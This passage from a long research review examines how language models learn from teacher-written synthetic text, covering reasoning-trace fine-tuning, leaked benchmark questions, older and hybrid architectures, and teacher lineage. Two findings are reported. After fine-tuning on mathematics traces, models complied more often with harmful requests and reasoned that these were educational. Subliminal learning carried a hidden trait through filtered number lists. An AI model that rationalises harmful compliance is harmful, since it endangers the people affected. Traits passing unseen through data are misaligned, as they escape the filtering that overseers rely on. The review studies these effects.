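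The losses may also overstate how much ability disappeared. HaluEval questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would be right about half the time. A score of 2.3% more likely means that the model failed to give usable answers. Huan and colleagues found signs of the same problem when the fine-tuned model wrote a resignation email. It ranked 158 tokens differently from the original model, including many that belong in a mathematics trace, such as "Wait" and "Hmm". The model trained with reinforcement learning ranked only 14 differently. The fine-tuned model seems to have carried the habits of long reasoning into tasks that don't call for them.

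### Longer training and more solutions

Later work suggests that this damage can be temporary. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model on about 20,000 correct mathematics solutions, also written by Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, they too found large gains in mathematics, small ones in science and programming, and losses in instruction following. When they continued for eight passes, scores on many of the other tests fell at first, then rose above their starting level.

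Longer training repeats examples more often and updates the weights more times. To separate these effects, Ren and colleagues compared three runs with 640 updates each. The first two used the same number of examples per update, so they differed only in whether the student saw many solutions once or fewer solutions repeatedly. The third used eight times as many examples per update.

| Test | Before training | 20,000 solutions, one pass | 2,500 solutions, eight passes | 20,000 solutions, eight passes |
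|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 77.8 | 92.9 | 94.9 | 95.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 14.7 | 48.0 | 61.7 | 66.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5 | 45.4 | 51.7 | 55.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 44.1 | 46.8 | 59.9 | 63.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (exams in many subjects) | 61.8 | 70.5 | 73.6 | 74.4 |
| IFEval | 64.2 | 59.8 | 63.4 | 68.9 |

For the single pass, the average gain in programming, science and exams was 0.27 times the average gain on the two mathematics tests. Repeating an eighth of the solutions eight times raised this ratio to 0.43, and repeating the full set raised it to 0.48. Repetition therefore made the gain broader as well as larger. Ren and colleagues also found that answers grew very long early in training, while scores were low, and became shorter as the scores recovered, so the students seem to have copied the length of the traces before they learned to use it.

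Some of what the student learned was a general way of working. In a separate run, it trained on traces from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. These traces are full of trial, checking and backtracking but contain no science and very little mathematics. The student's score still rose from 14.7% to 41.7% on AIME 2024, from 44.1% to 53.0% on GPQA Diamond and from 37.5% to 43.8% on LiveCodeBench, though it fell slightly on IFEval. Traces for programming problems raised AIME 2024 further, to 60.3%, not far below the 66.0% from mathematics traces. The student probably had much of the needed knowledge already, so the gains may come from elicitation that happens to work across several subjects.

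Students in this experiment also did better when trained on the teacher's text than on text written by people. Ren and colleagues trained one student on human-written solutions to the same problems from NuminaMath, many of which were short or skipped steps. Its LiveCodeBench score fell from 37.5% to 20.4%, and its IFEval score from 64.2% to 52.8%. Another student, trained only on the summaries that Qwen3-32B wrote after its reasoning, reached 40.3% on LiveCodeBench and 71.7% on IFEval. Because the model's text was careful and the human text was uneven, this result doesn't show that a model's solutions are better than good ones written by people.

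The breadth of the gain depended heavily on the student. With the same mathematics traces and schedule, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved in many areas, while a 1.7-billion-parameter one gained little or got worse on every test. Size alone was not enough, since InternLM2.5-20B, a larger model that was weaker at reasoning, barely improved in mathematics from the Countdown traces, moving from 1.7% to 2.3% on AIME 2024.

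Unwanted behavior can transfer too. After training on mathematics traces, all three models that Ren and colleagues tested complied more often with harmful requests. Their reasoning often justified complying, for instance by treating the request as educational. Such reasoning appeared in 67.3% of replies after training with traces, 31.0% after training on the summaries alone and 6.3% before either kind of training.

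Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, examined a different weakness of the earlier comparison. In their reinforcement learning runs, the model makes eight attempts at each problem, whereas a fine-tuned student usually sees one solution. They trained Qwen2.5-7B both ways. With one solution per problem, fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning in mathematics but did worse on twelve other reasoning tests. They then gave the fine-tuned student as many solutions as reinforcement learning had used, about 138,000, of which some 98,000 had wrong final answers. With these, the student did about as well as reinforcement learning on the other tests too.

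They attribute this to larger sets containing more of the rare solution methods. They had a model label the methods in each solution, which gave 138 distinct methods. Students trained on larger sets used the rare ones more often in other subjects. This fits Guo and colleagues' account, in which repeated solutions slowly reveal a teacher's less common skills.

Hou and colleagues also compared two teachers, the stronger model Qwen3-14B and the student's own base model after reinforcement learning. Text from the improved base model gave a broader gain, and the stronger teacher helped breadth mainly by adding variety. The best mixture at the full data size took 90% of its solutions from the improved base model and 10% from Qwen3-14B, and it beat reinforcement learning on the other reasoning tests.

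The averages in this study need the same caution as Huan and colleagues' index. Reinforcement learning raised the average on the twelve tests from 33.8 to 43.8, but about 8 of the 10 points came from three tests on which the original model had scored very poorly. One was MMLU-Pro, where its score rose from 9.2% to 45.7%. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so 9.2% is about what guessing would give. The model probably learned to give its answers in a form that the scoring program could read, since mathematics practice is unlikely to have taught it that much law, history and biology. The student trained on Qwen3-14B's text scored 1.1%, well below guessing, which also suggests a formatting problem.

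These experiments show that fine-tuning on a teacher's text can give more than narrow gains. Ren and colleagues found that fine-tuning beat reinforcement learning on all five reasoning tests when both used the same problems and number of updates, though not the same amount of computation. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise lists long traces, enough training and good data among the conditions for wider gains. But none of the three studies included long practical tasks, so their evidence for broad gains covers only fairly short questions and requests.

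### Leaked questions and shortcuts

A student can also appear to have gained a general ability because its training text contained the test. This is a particular risk with synthetic data. A teacher trained on a test question may reproduce it in new words, and a filter for exact matches will miss the reworded question.

The most direct check is to write new questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. The problems matched the widely used GSM8K in number of steps and size of answers. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. People who solved problems against the clock did about equally well on both sets. A model that scores much lower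 on the new problems has therefore probably learned something specific to the old ones.

Microsoft's phi models, known for training on generated textbooks, were among those whose scores dropped. Phi-2 fell from 56.6% to 50.4% and phi-1.5 from 32.4% to 27.4%, while four later Phi-3 models lost 1 to 4 points. GPT-4o barely changed, from 93.1% to 92.9%. The size of the drop also depended on the prompt, and phi-2 lost only 3.4 points with a different one. Scores also fell for models not known for synthetic text, such as Llama 3 8B, which lost 5.4 points.

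Phi-2 still solved half of the new problems, so most of its ability was real. But the drop was large enough to change how it compared with Llama 2 70B, a model with more than 25 times as many parameters. Phi-2 was slightly ahead on the old test, where Llama 2 70B scored 55.2%, but 4 points behind on the new one.

Leaked questions explain only part of these drops. Models that gave higher probabilities to the text of GSM8K tended to drop more, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd, a model trained with synthetic data on solution steps, fell from 82.6% to 75.4% even though it gave GSM8K questions a relatively low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model used to grade its steps had passed on the correct lines of reasoning without the questions. If so, a search for copied questions would not have found the leak. GSM1k can expose this kind of overfitting, but passing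 it shows only that a model can solve new problems in the same subject and format.

Students might also learn shortcuts that work on ordinary tests and fail elsewhere. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (Zhang and Pavlick, 2025) studied this with a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. A common shortcut is to answer yes whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first. This fails on a pair such as "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". HANS, a test built from such pairs, is used to check whether a model relies on the shortcut.

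Zhang and Pavlick fine-tuned one copy of Llama-2-7B to write new examples and other copies to do the task. They expected training on the generated examples to raise scores on the ordinary test and lower them on HANS. This happened clearly for only one of six starting models. In most settings, though, training on the same number of original examples raised HANS scores more, or lowered them less, than training on generated ones. When they selected generated examples that fit the shortcut perfectly, accuracy fell towards zero on pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

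Their counts may explain why the unselected text did so little damage. Pairs with complete word overlap were about twice as common in the generated text as in the original. But "yes" was the right label for about 92% of these pairs in the generated text and 90% in the original, so the shortcut of answering "yes" to them was hardly more accurate than before. The experiment covered only one task, and its generator was the same kind of model as the students, so a stronger teacher could pass on different or fewer shortcuts.

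## Older and different architectures trained on new data

Almost all the student models so far were recent transformers, so their gains are weak evidence about older architectures. In small experiments, better web text has helped transformer recipes from 2019 and 2025 by similar amounts. Some largely recurrent networks have also learned mathematics and programming from solutions that transformers generated. But LSTMs fall further behind transformers as training runs grow, and networks with a fixed-size memory have trouble repeating text exactly, whatever data they trained on.

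### Old transformer recipes on newer web text

The most direct test of old transformers is an experiment published on Dwarkesh Patel's site, which paired each of seven training recipes with each of seven web corpora from the same years. Between GPT-2's recipe (2019) and OLMo 2's (2025), developers changed the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, the way the network represents word order, and the normalization that keeps its internal values in range. Among the corpora, OpenWebText (2019) has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb (2025) draws on a far larger crawl, and its makers chose pages with much more sophisticated filters.

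The experimenters trained models at five compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. A smaller model can process more text for the same compute, so they tried several model sizes at each budget and kept the size with the lowest held-out loss. This gave them curves of benchmark score against compute. To get a multiplier for a new corpus, they took a score that models trained on the old corpus reached at some budget, found the smallest budget at which models trained on the new corpus reached it, and divided the old budget by the new one.

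At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvements in text produced a 12.0-fold gain, compared with a 3.7-fold gain from six years of improvements in recipes. By these figures, a model trained with GPT-2's recipe on 2025 text should outperform one trained with OLMo 2's recipe on 2019 text.

Improvements from the recipe and the corpus also looked mostly independent, since their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. If only recent recipes could use the new text, separate effects would probably have explained much less. The remaining 12% includes chance differences between runs and any real interaction between recipe and corpus.

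The compute multipliers, however, do not simply multiply. The product of 12.0 and 3.7 is about 44, but a direct comparison of the 2019 recipe on 2019 text with the 2025 recipe on 2025 text gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Gains in score can add up even when the multipliers overlap, because an extra point takes more compute at some score levels than at others. If the 12-fold gain holds for GPT-2's recipe, switching to OLMo 2's recipe on the new text gave a further gain of only about 1.25-fold, although the uncertainty is large.

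These results are encouraging for the claim about older architectures but don't settle it, because none of the experiments tested synthetic text and the models were tiny. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters. The experimenters suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models, which have spare capacity. They also think the main value of newer recipes has been to make very large training runs possible. Even at this small scale, their version of GPT-3's recipe was unstable on one corpus, the Pile.

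The tests were easy, and they favored models trained on some kinds of text. Models trained on the Pile, which includes medical papers, legal opinions and computer code, scored much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. The experimenters think this is because training on such text helps little with questions written in ordinary English web prose. Part of the 12-fold gain may therefore come from training text that suits the tests better.

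Beren Millidge had proposed a similar experiment, with Qwen3's training set as the newer data. He thinks Qwen3's architecture and training setup are practically identical to those of Llama 2, a much weaker model, and that the difference in capability comes almost entirely from the data. He describes Qwen3's data as larger and full of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. An experiment with public web text leaves out the synthetic data central to his explanation.

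### A gap that grows with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained an LSTM, a modern transformer and a "retro" transformer with four later improvements removed, all on the same text. The models were very small, with at most 29 million parameters. For each pair, they estimated how much more compute the weaker design needed to reach the same loss.

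The retro transformer stayed behind the modern one by a roughly constant factor. The LSTM fell further behind as the loss target got harder, needing 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

A short calculation shows why a handicap can grow. Suppose the loss of each design falls towards the same floor E as compute C increases:

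L − E = a/C^b,

where a and b are constants for that design. If a transformer with exponent b_T reaches some loss using compute C, an LSTM with exponent b_L needs compute proportional to C^(b_T/b_L) to match it. Dividing by C gives a handicap proportional to C^(b_T/b_L − 1). This is constant when the exponents are equal, as they nearly were for the two transformers. It keeps growing when b_T is larger, as it was in the comparison with the LSTM.

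A fixed compute saving from better text could therefore offset the LSTM's handicap only in small training runs. If the 12-fold gain from newer web text applied to LSTMs, an LSTM trained on that text could overcome a 7.9-fold handicap against a transformer trained on old text, but not a 29-fold one. This comparison is rough because the gain was measured by benchmark scores and the handicap by loss. Gundlach and colleagues extend their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical training budget for notable models in 2023, and estimate that replacing LSTMs with early transformers reduced the compute needed at that scale by a factor of 352.

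That figure is an extrapolation far beyond their experiments. They also used a plain single-layer LSTM, and researchers have spent much less effort tuning large LSTMs than large transformers, so better settings might narrow the gap. Better training text might also change how quickly an LSTM improves with compute, but Gundlach and colleagues did not compare datasets.

They also cite evidence that some text corpora bring larger gains than others. In a comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another, while the DCLM paper reported a 10-fold gain for its new dataset. So the 12-fold gain is plausible for an unusually good corpus, but not every newer dataset will bring a gain that large.

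Among the older architectures in these results, early transformers are less efficient than newer ones by a fairly steady amount, which better text can outweigh, while LSTMs fall further behind as the training run grows.

### Matching GPT-2 for $73

Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, an open program for training small chat models, combines new text, training methods and hardware. In a note quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy puts the original cost of training GPT-2 at about $43,000. In January 2026, a model trained with nanochat for about three hours beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests at a cost of about $73, a roughly 600-fold reduction in seven years.

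In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes offers one possible breakdown of the saving:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (software optimization) × 8 (better text) = 600.

Byrnes says these are guesses and that he is far from an expert on the subject. He bases the factor of 8 for text on the much greater care that went into FineWeb-Edu, the educational web pages nanochat trained on. On a logarithmic scale, that factor would account for about a third of the total saving. But nobody has published the obvious check, which is to train a model with GPT-2's recipe on FineWeb-Edu, using the same compute as nanochat, and give it the same 22 tests.

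A later change to nanochat better shows the effect of text alone. In March 2026, a contributor replaced its already good dataset with Nvidia's ClimbMix, and the time needed to beat GPT-2 fell from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, a 1.37-fold speedup.

Recipes can also matter far more than the 3.7-fold gain suggests. The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to a fixed loss on fixed web text as fast as possible. METR (2026), an AI evaluation group, counts 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold gain. However, contestants tune their programs for one model size and one target, and METR warns that what matters at 124 million parameters is probably very different from what matters above 100 billion.

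The contest also shows how much the answer depends on what counts as the same architecture. By the end, the record-setting model is still a small transformer, but contestants have changed its internal connections, optimizer and schedule. GPT-2's design with a modern optimizer would be a fairer test of the architecture than GPT-2's complete recipe, which would better test what was possible in 2019.

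### Passing ability to other kinds of network

Researchers began training recurrent students with transformer teachers soon after transformers became standard. In 2019, Tang and colleagues trained a small LSTM to match the output scores of BERT, an early transformer, on tasks such as deciding whether a film review was positive. The LSTM did better than one trained only on human labels. But each student could do only one task, and the method needed the teacher's scores as well as its answers.

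Newer recurrent networks such as Mamba and Gated DeltaNet are much easier to train than LSTMs. They still carry a fixed-size memory from token to token, but they update it with a simple linear rule that lets training process many tokens in parallel. Linear attention is closely related. Hybrid models combine such layers with some of the attention layers that transformers use to look back at individual earlier tokens.

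Many methods for turning a transformer into one of these networks don't rely on text generated by the teacher. In *Attention to Mamba*, Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026) used Pythia-1B, a transformer with about a billion parameters, as the teacher. They copied most of its weights into the student, trained new layers to imitate the output of the old attention layers, and then fine-tuned the student on OpenWebText. After 10 billion tokens, about 3% of what the teacher had trained on, the student reached a perplexity of 14.01, close to the teacher's 13.86.

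Most of the success came from copying weights and matching layers. When Moudgil and colleagues tried to distill the transformer directly into an ordinary Mamba network, perplexity stayed above 100. Since the training text was ordinary web pages, their success is not evidence that training on text generated by a teacher can transfer the teacher's abilities to another architecture.

*Data Efficient Any Transformer-to-Mamba Distillation via Attention Bridge* (2025) describes training a Mamba student to reproduce quantities inside the teacher's attention layers, and then the teacher's next-token probabilities. This method also needs access to the teacher's internals, which a developer who only buys another company's text does not have. *M1* (2025) reports that a hybrid reasoning model made by distillation and fine-tuning is comparable in mathematics to other reasoning models of its size.

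Zhao, Wu and Kong (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning without Attention*, used only text to train Mamba Codestral, an existing code model with 7 billion parameters and no attention layers. They fine-tuned it on about 1.9 million problems with solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, then on about 730,000 more, many of them harder. It scored 35.2% on AIME 2024 and 29.9% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 32.6% and 26.9% for Gemma 3 27B, a transformer almost four times as large.

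A version of the student fine-tuned only on programming solutions scored 1.7% on AIME 2024. Most of the student's 35.2% therefore came from the rest of the training material.

Transformers have gained more from similar text, however. DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter Llama student reached 50.4% on AIME 2024 and 39.6% on LiveCodeBench after training on only 800,000 samples from R1. The starting models and training sets differed, so Mamba's design may not explain the gap. When Zhao and colleagues specialized the Mamba student in mathematics, its AIME score rose to 42.9%, but its LiveCodeBench score fell to 20.3%.

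### The same text for a transformer and a hybrid

Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, ran a much better controlled comparison, which showed that a newer architecture can learn more from the same text. They replaced three of every four attention layers in the design of Olmo 3 7B, a transformer, with Gated DeltaNet layers, and trained the new network on largely the same data, up to 6 trillion tokens. The hybrid reached the transformer's score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, with 49% fewer tokens, and matched its loss on web text with 35% fewer.

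The older architecture still gained about as much from better text. After the main pretraining run, both models went through mid-training, a shorter stage on specially selected data.

| Test | Transformer before | Transformer after | Hybrid before | Hybrid after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 59.8 | 27.0 | 61.2 |
| Code | 19.6 | 32.1 | 17.1 | 32.9 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 48.6 | 65.9 | 52.2 | 68.6 |
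| MMLU-Pro | 31.2 | 36.6 | 35.7 | 43.1 |

The transformer gained slightly more in mathematics and on BBH, and the hybrid gained slightly more on the other two. Both models trained on almost the same data, although the hybrid's version was lightly filtered, and Merrill and colleagues merged two separate training runs on it.

Fine-tuning on reasoning traces gave less even results. Nathan Lambert, who led this part of the project, writes in his Interconnects newsletter post *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* that most of the early post-training data in the Olmo recipe comes from stronger teacher models. The scores below were measured after that fine-tuning.

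| Test | Transformer | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.9 | 80.5 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 20.8 | 25.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 77.9 | 80.4 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 45.8 | 47.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 66.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 55.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 65.5 |

The hybrid clearly learned to use long reasoning from the traces, since versions of both models trained to answer directly, without long traces, scored only 6.7% on AIME 2024. Although it started from a stronger base model, the hybrid ended up slightly behind the transformer in competition mathematics and programming. The direct-answer hybrid fell behind in mathematics only after a further stage of training on preferred and rejected replies, when it scored 10.1% on AIME 2024 and the transformer scored 23.5%. It still led on LiveCodeBench, 22.0% to 18.8%.

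Lambert's best guess is that the hybrid is a "sufficiently different student" and may need different teachers. This would fit the earlier finding that the best problem solver is often not the best teacher for a given student. But the gap may have more ordinary causes. Merrill and colleagues found that the hybrid's scores dropped sharply under some software settings, because small rounding errors can build up as the network updates its memory. They had also prepared the hybrid for long texts in a slightly different way. The experiment shows that training on text can transfer most of a reasoning ability to a substantially different network, but it cannot determine what causes the remaining gap.

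Commercial developers have also trained strong hybrids. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes a model made mostly of Mamba-2 layers, pretrained on 20 trillion tokens, that matches or beats Qwen3-8B on reasoning tests. Nvidia used its own data and produced the final model by compressing a larger one, so the result shows what hybrids can do but doesn't isolate the effect of the training text.

### What a fixed-size memory can't recall

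Average loss can make different architectures look more alike than they are. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Mamba models of about 420 million parameters on three web corpora. They plotted each model's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. Changing the corpus moved the curve a lot, while changing from Llama to Mamba hardly moved it. So on tests like these, a Mamba network and a transformer with the same training data and loss should do about equally well. The study did not include synthetic corpora or address how much compute each design needs to reach a given loss.

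Moudgil and colleagues' converted model is an exception. Its perplexity nearly matched the teacher's, but it scored 32.7% on LAMBADA, compared with the teacher's 42.1%. In about 80% of LAMBADA passages, the missing last word appears earlier in the passage, so the ability to look back and find it helps.

A simple copying task shows the difficulty. A network reads a random string of n tokens and then has to write it out again. A purely recurrent network must do this from its memory alone. If the memory holds B bits, it can be in at most 2^B different states. With V possible tokens, there are V^n possible strings. When V^n is greater than 2^B, at least two strings leave the memory in the same state, and the network cannot tell them apart. To copy every string correctly, it therefore needs

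n ≤ B/log₂V.

With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, each random token takes 15.6 bits, so a 1,000-bit memory can hold at most 64 of them. The network can learn from training data what to keep and how to encode it efficiently, but no data can raise this limit. Ordinary prose is more predictable than random tokens, so a network can store more of it, but the amount is still limited.

Real memories are much larger. Each recurrent layer in Olmo Hybrid stores about 550,000 numbers of 16 bits, which by this calculation is room for more than half a million random tokens. Problems begin much sooner because of the way the layer stores information. Each of its 30 parts, called heads, keeps a matrix S. In simplified form, the head stores a value v under a key k by adding vkᵀ to S, and looks it up again by multiplying S by the key. After it has stored several items, looking up item j gives

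S k_j = v_j + Σ v_i (k_i · k_j),

where the sum covers all the other items and each key has length 1. The sum is unwanted interference. It disappears only if all the keys are at right angles to one another, and since each key in Olmo Hybrid has 96 numbers, at most 96 keys can be. A 97th item will overlap with the others. Gated DeltaNet reduces the problem by erasing old entries, and the model has many heads and layers, but the memory remains approximate.

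A transformer avoids this by keeping a separate entry for every token, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. In Moudgil and colleagues' measurements, Pythia-1B used 128 MiB for about 1,000 tokens of text and 2,048 MiB for 16,000, while the converted model used 32 MiB at both lengths.

In *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026), the Allen Institute for AI, which develops the Olmo models, compares a trained transformer, hybrid and purely recurrent model, each with a billion parameters. The hybrid and the purely recurrent model were better than the transformer at predicting meaningful words that had not appeared earlier in the passage. As expected, the purely recurrent model was worse than the other two at predicting tokens that repeated earlier text.

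Keeping a few attention layers seems to solve much of the problem. When the developers had extended both models to long texts by the same method, Olmo Hybrid scored 76.9% and Olmo 3 scored 70.9% on a test of finding information in 64,000-token texts.

Transformers have their own weakness, which is keeping track of something that changes many times, such as the position of a ball under one of three cups that someone keeps swapping. Training text can help if its solutions state the ball's position after every swap, because this turns one long calculation into many short ones. Training text could similarly teach a recurrent network to restate facts shortly before it needs them. But this won't help when the user supplies a long contract and then asks for the exact wording of a clause, because by then the network may have lost the words it would have to restate.

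### The experiment nobody has published

No published study appears to have run the full test described at the start, which trains an old and a new architecture, each with and without synthetic text. The experiment on Patel's site did not use synthetic text. Merrill and colleagues trained two architectures on nearly the same teacher-generated text, but did not train matching models without it. Neither study compared strong and weak teachers on an old architecture.

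A small version of this test would use two recipes to train models on three kinds of data: natural text alone, natural text with text from a weak teacher, and natural text with text from a strong teacher. Running each of the six combinations three times would take 18 runs and cost about $1,300 at nanochat's price of $73 a run, plus the cost of generating the text. FinePhrase could serve as the weak teacher's text. The test would be informative about rewritten web pages and basic knowledge. But finding out whether an old architecture can learn difficult reasoning from a frontier model would take much larger students, and old recipes are most likely to become unstable at those sizes.

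## Whether teacher and student must be related

A student can learn mathematics or programming from text written by an unrelated teacher, although a related one often teaches somewhat better. Being related matters far more for hidden traits, which can pass to the student through text that seems to have nothing to do with them.

Related models share a lineage, meaning some of their pretraining history, which is different from sharing an architecture. Qwen1.5-32B and Qwen2.5-32B have the same architecture but had different pretraining data. The Mamba student that Moudgil and colleagues made from Pythia-1B has a different architecture from its teacher but inherited most of the teacher's weights. Models are most closely related when they start from the same trained weights. Models of different sizes from one release cannot share weights, but they usually learn from similar data. Successive generations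 from one company may have less in common than their names suggest.

### Text written without a prompt

In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that lineage had a strong effect. They prompted base models, which have had no training after pretraining, with only the marker that opens a document and let them write from there. They collected about 5 million tokens from each source and removed passages that overlapped with benchmark questions. Then they trained copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, each on one source, for 40 passes at a very low learning rate.

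The student gained most from text it generated itself, which improved its scores in reasoning, mathematics and code, though the largest gain on GSM8K soon faded. Text from Qwen2.5-7B, its larger relative, came second. Text from Qwen3-8B, a stronger model with a different training recipe, helped less. Text from Llama-3.2-1B helped least and often lowered scores. An equal amount of ordinary text from a public multilingual collection did not improve GSM8K scores and made the student steadily worse at code.

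Alemohammad and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-1B on text from Qwen2.5-0.5B to test whether Qwen text is simply better. The Llama student did no better than it did with its own text, and it did worse on HellaSwag and ARC, so Qwen text is not good for every student. But the Llama student gained little from any source. Training on its own text slightly improved its scores on multiple-choice tests, did not improve its mathematics, and clearly worsened its code.

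Neither the text's similarity to GSM8K questions nor its probability under the student model explained the gains. When the researchers split the Qwen text by its similarity to those questions, both parts raised the GSM8K score by about the same amount. For the main comparison, the source models generated text at a sampling temperature of 1.25, which makes unlikely tokens more common. The Qwen student's average loss was 9.10 nats per token on its own text and 9.01 on Llama's, but only its own text helped.

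Much of the text was probably close to noise, since a loss of 9.1 corresponds to a perplexity of about 9,000, compared with about 27 for a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 on web pages. In theory, a student also gains little from training on its own text. If it trains on its own unaltered samples, q and p in the earlier derivation are equal, and the average update at the start of training is zero. If the samples are drawn at a temperature of 1.25, q is proportional to p^0.8, so training mostly lowers the probability the student gives to its most likely tokens.

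Alemohammad and colleagues therefore suggest that the training brings out abilities the student already has. Rehearsal of memorized text is unlikely to explain the gains, because in a similar run Pythia-6.9B gained about 2.5 points on ARC while the number of prose passages it could reproduce from its pretraining data fell from about 540 to 34.

The ranking of sources may not apply to the text that developers use. It comes mainly from tests on one very small student, and the researchers warn against treating it as universal. FinePhrase has nearly 100,000 times as many tokens as each of these corpora, and its teacher rewrote real web pages. Training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to selected problems produced strong reasoning models from both Qwen and Llama.

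### Selected answers and several student families

An earlier experiment had suggested that useful text can suit many students. Li, Yu and Xiong (2024), in *Montessori-Instruct*, measured what a single example does for a student:

influence = loss on reference data before training − loss after one training step on the example.

The teacher, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, was trained on pairs of examples with positive and negative influence to write more of the helpful kind. After two rounds of this training, 10,000 of its examples produced a better Llama-3-8B student than 10,000 from GPT-4o, a stronger model. The students scored 7.09 and 5.92 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where another model grades conversations.

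Li, Yu and Xiong then fitted the teacher to a student with only 1.1 billion parameters and used the resulting text to train four larger models, one each from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. All four did better than with text from the unadjusted teacher. So most of what made the text useful to the small student also helped the larger models. The experiment did not test whether each model would have gained more from text from a teacher fitted to it.

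Newer work on reasoning traces points the same way. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* crossed eleven teachers with five students, using solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems. These are some of the average scores on four mathematics tests:

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Llama-3.1-8B student | Qwen2.5-7B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 28.2 | 51.8 |
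| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 28.1 | 47.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 27.1 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 26.5 | 52.0 |
| Nemotron-Super | 82.3 | 23.7 | 48.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 15.2 | 40.7 |

Nemotron-Super is the only Llama descendant among the teachers, yet the Llama student learned more from several Qwen models and from R1. The two students' rankings of the eleven teachers correlate at about 0.8. If lineage determined which text was useful, the rankings should have differed much more.

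Likelihood was again a weak guide. The student's average loss on a teacher's solutions had a correlation of only 0.49 with the results, and the teacher's own score did worse still, at 0.23. A ratio of two sums over the tokens in the solutions reached 0.86:

Σ min(rank, 100) / Σ (−ln p).

Here p is the probability the student gives to a token, and the most likely token has a rank of 1. A token with a probability of 0.1 and a rank of 2 gives 2/2.3 = 0.9, while one with a probability of 0.001 and a rank of 80 gives 80/6.9 = 11.6. Lower is better, so the best solutions use tokens that the student gives a low probability but still ranks near the top. A teacher from another model family can write such solutions. *From Weeks to Hours* had found loss alone useful for choosing a teacher, but it measured loss on reworded problems, not full solutions.

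The clearest advantage for related teachers comes from work in languages other than English. *Polyglot Teachers* (Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen, 2026) compared twelve teachers for students from four model families in Arabic, German and Indonesian. OLMo 3 7B Instruct ranked second for the OLMo student and tenth for each of the other three, while Qwen 3 8B ranked first for the Qwen student and sixth or seventh for the others. The scoring exaggerates this advantage somewhat, because one component rewards text to which the student's base model already assigns high probability. But Gemma 3 27B was among the three best teachers for every student, and no Llama teacher ranked higher than eighth for the Llama student.

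Zhang, Yang and colleagues (*Find Your Optimal Teacher*, 2025) compared the strongest teacher overall with the strongest one from the student's own family. Averaged over six tests, the same-family teacher gave better results by 3.5 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 1.8 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 1.2 for Qwen2.5-3B and 1.1 for Gemma-2-2B, but worse results by 0.5 points for Llama-3.2-3B. If the same-family teachers were smaller than the strongest teachers, part of the benefit may come from their simpler answers. The advantage was also smaller for larger Qwen students, which is another reason not to generalize from a student with half a billion parameters.

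*Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a similar change with size when a teacher grades the student's own work. A 0.6-billion-parameter student got the most useful signal from its own correct solutions, but on one test, a 1.7-billion-parameter student got a better signal from Qwen3-8B.

Even a closely related teacher can be slightly worse for a model than its own solutions. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B each did 2 to 3% worse on a programming test when trained on the other's solutions instead of their own.

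### Traits hidden in unrelated text

Shared lineage matters most in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first described in July 2025. In their basic experiment, the researchers tell the teacher in a prompt that it loves owls, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They remove anything that could refer to owls and fine-tune a student on the numbers. When asked for its favorite animal, the student names owls more often than a control student trained on numbers from a teacher without that prompt. The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student started from the same model.

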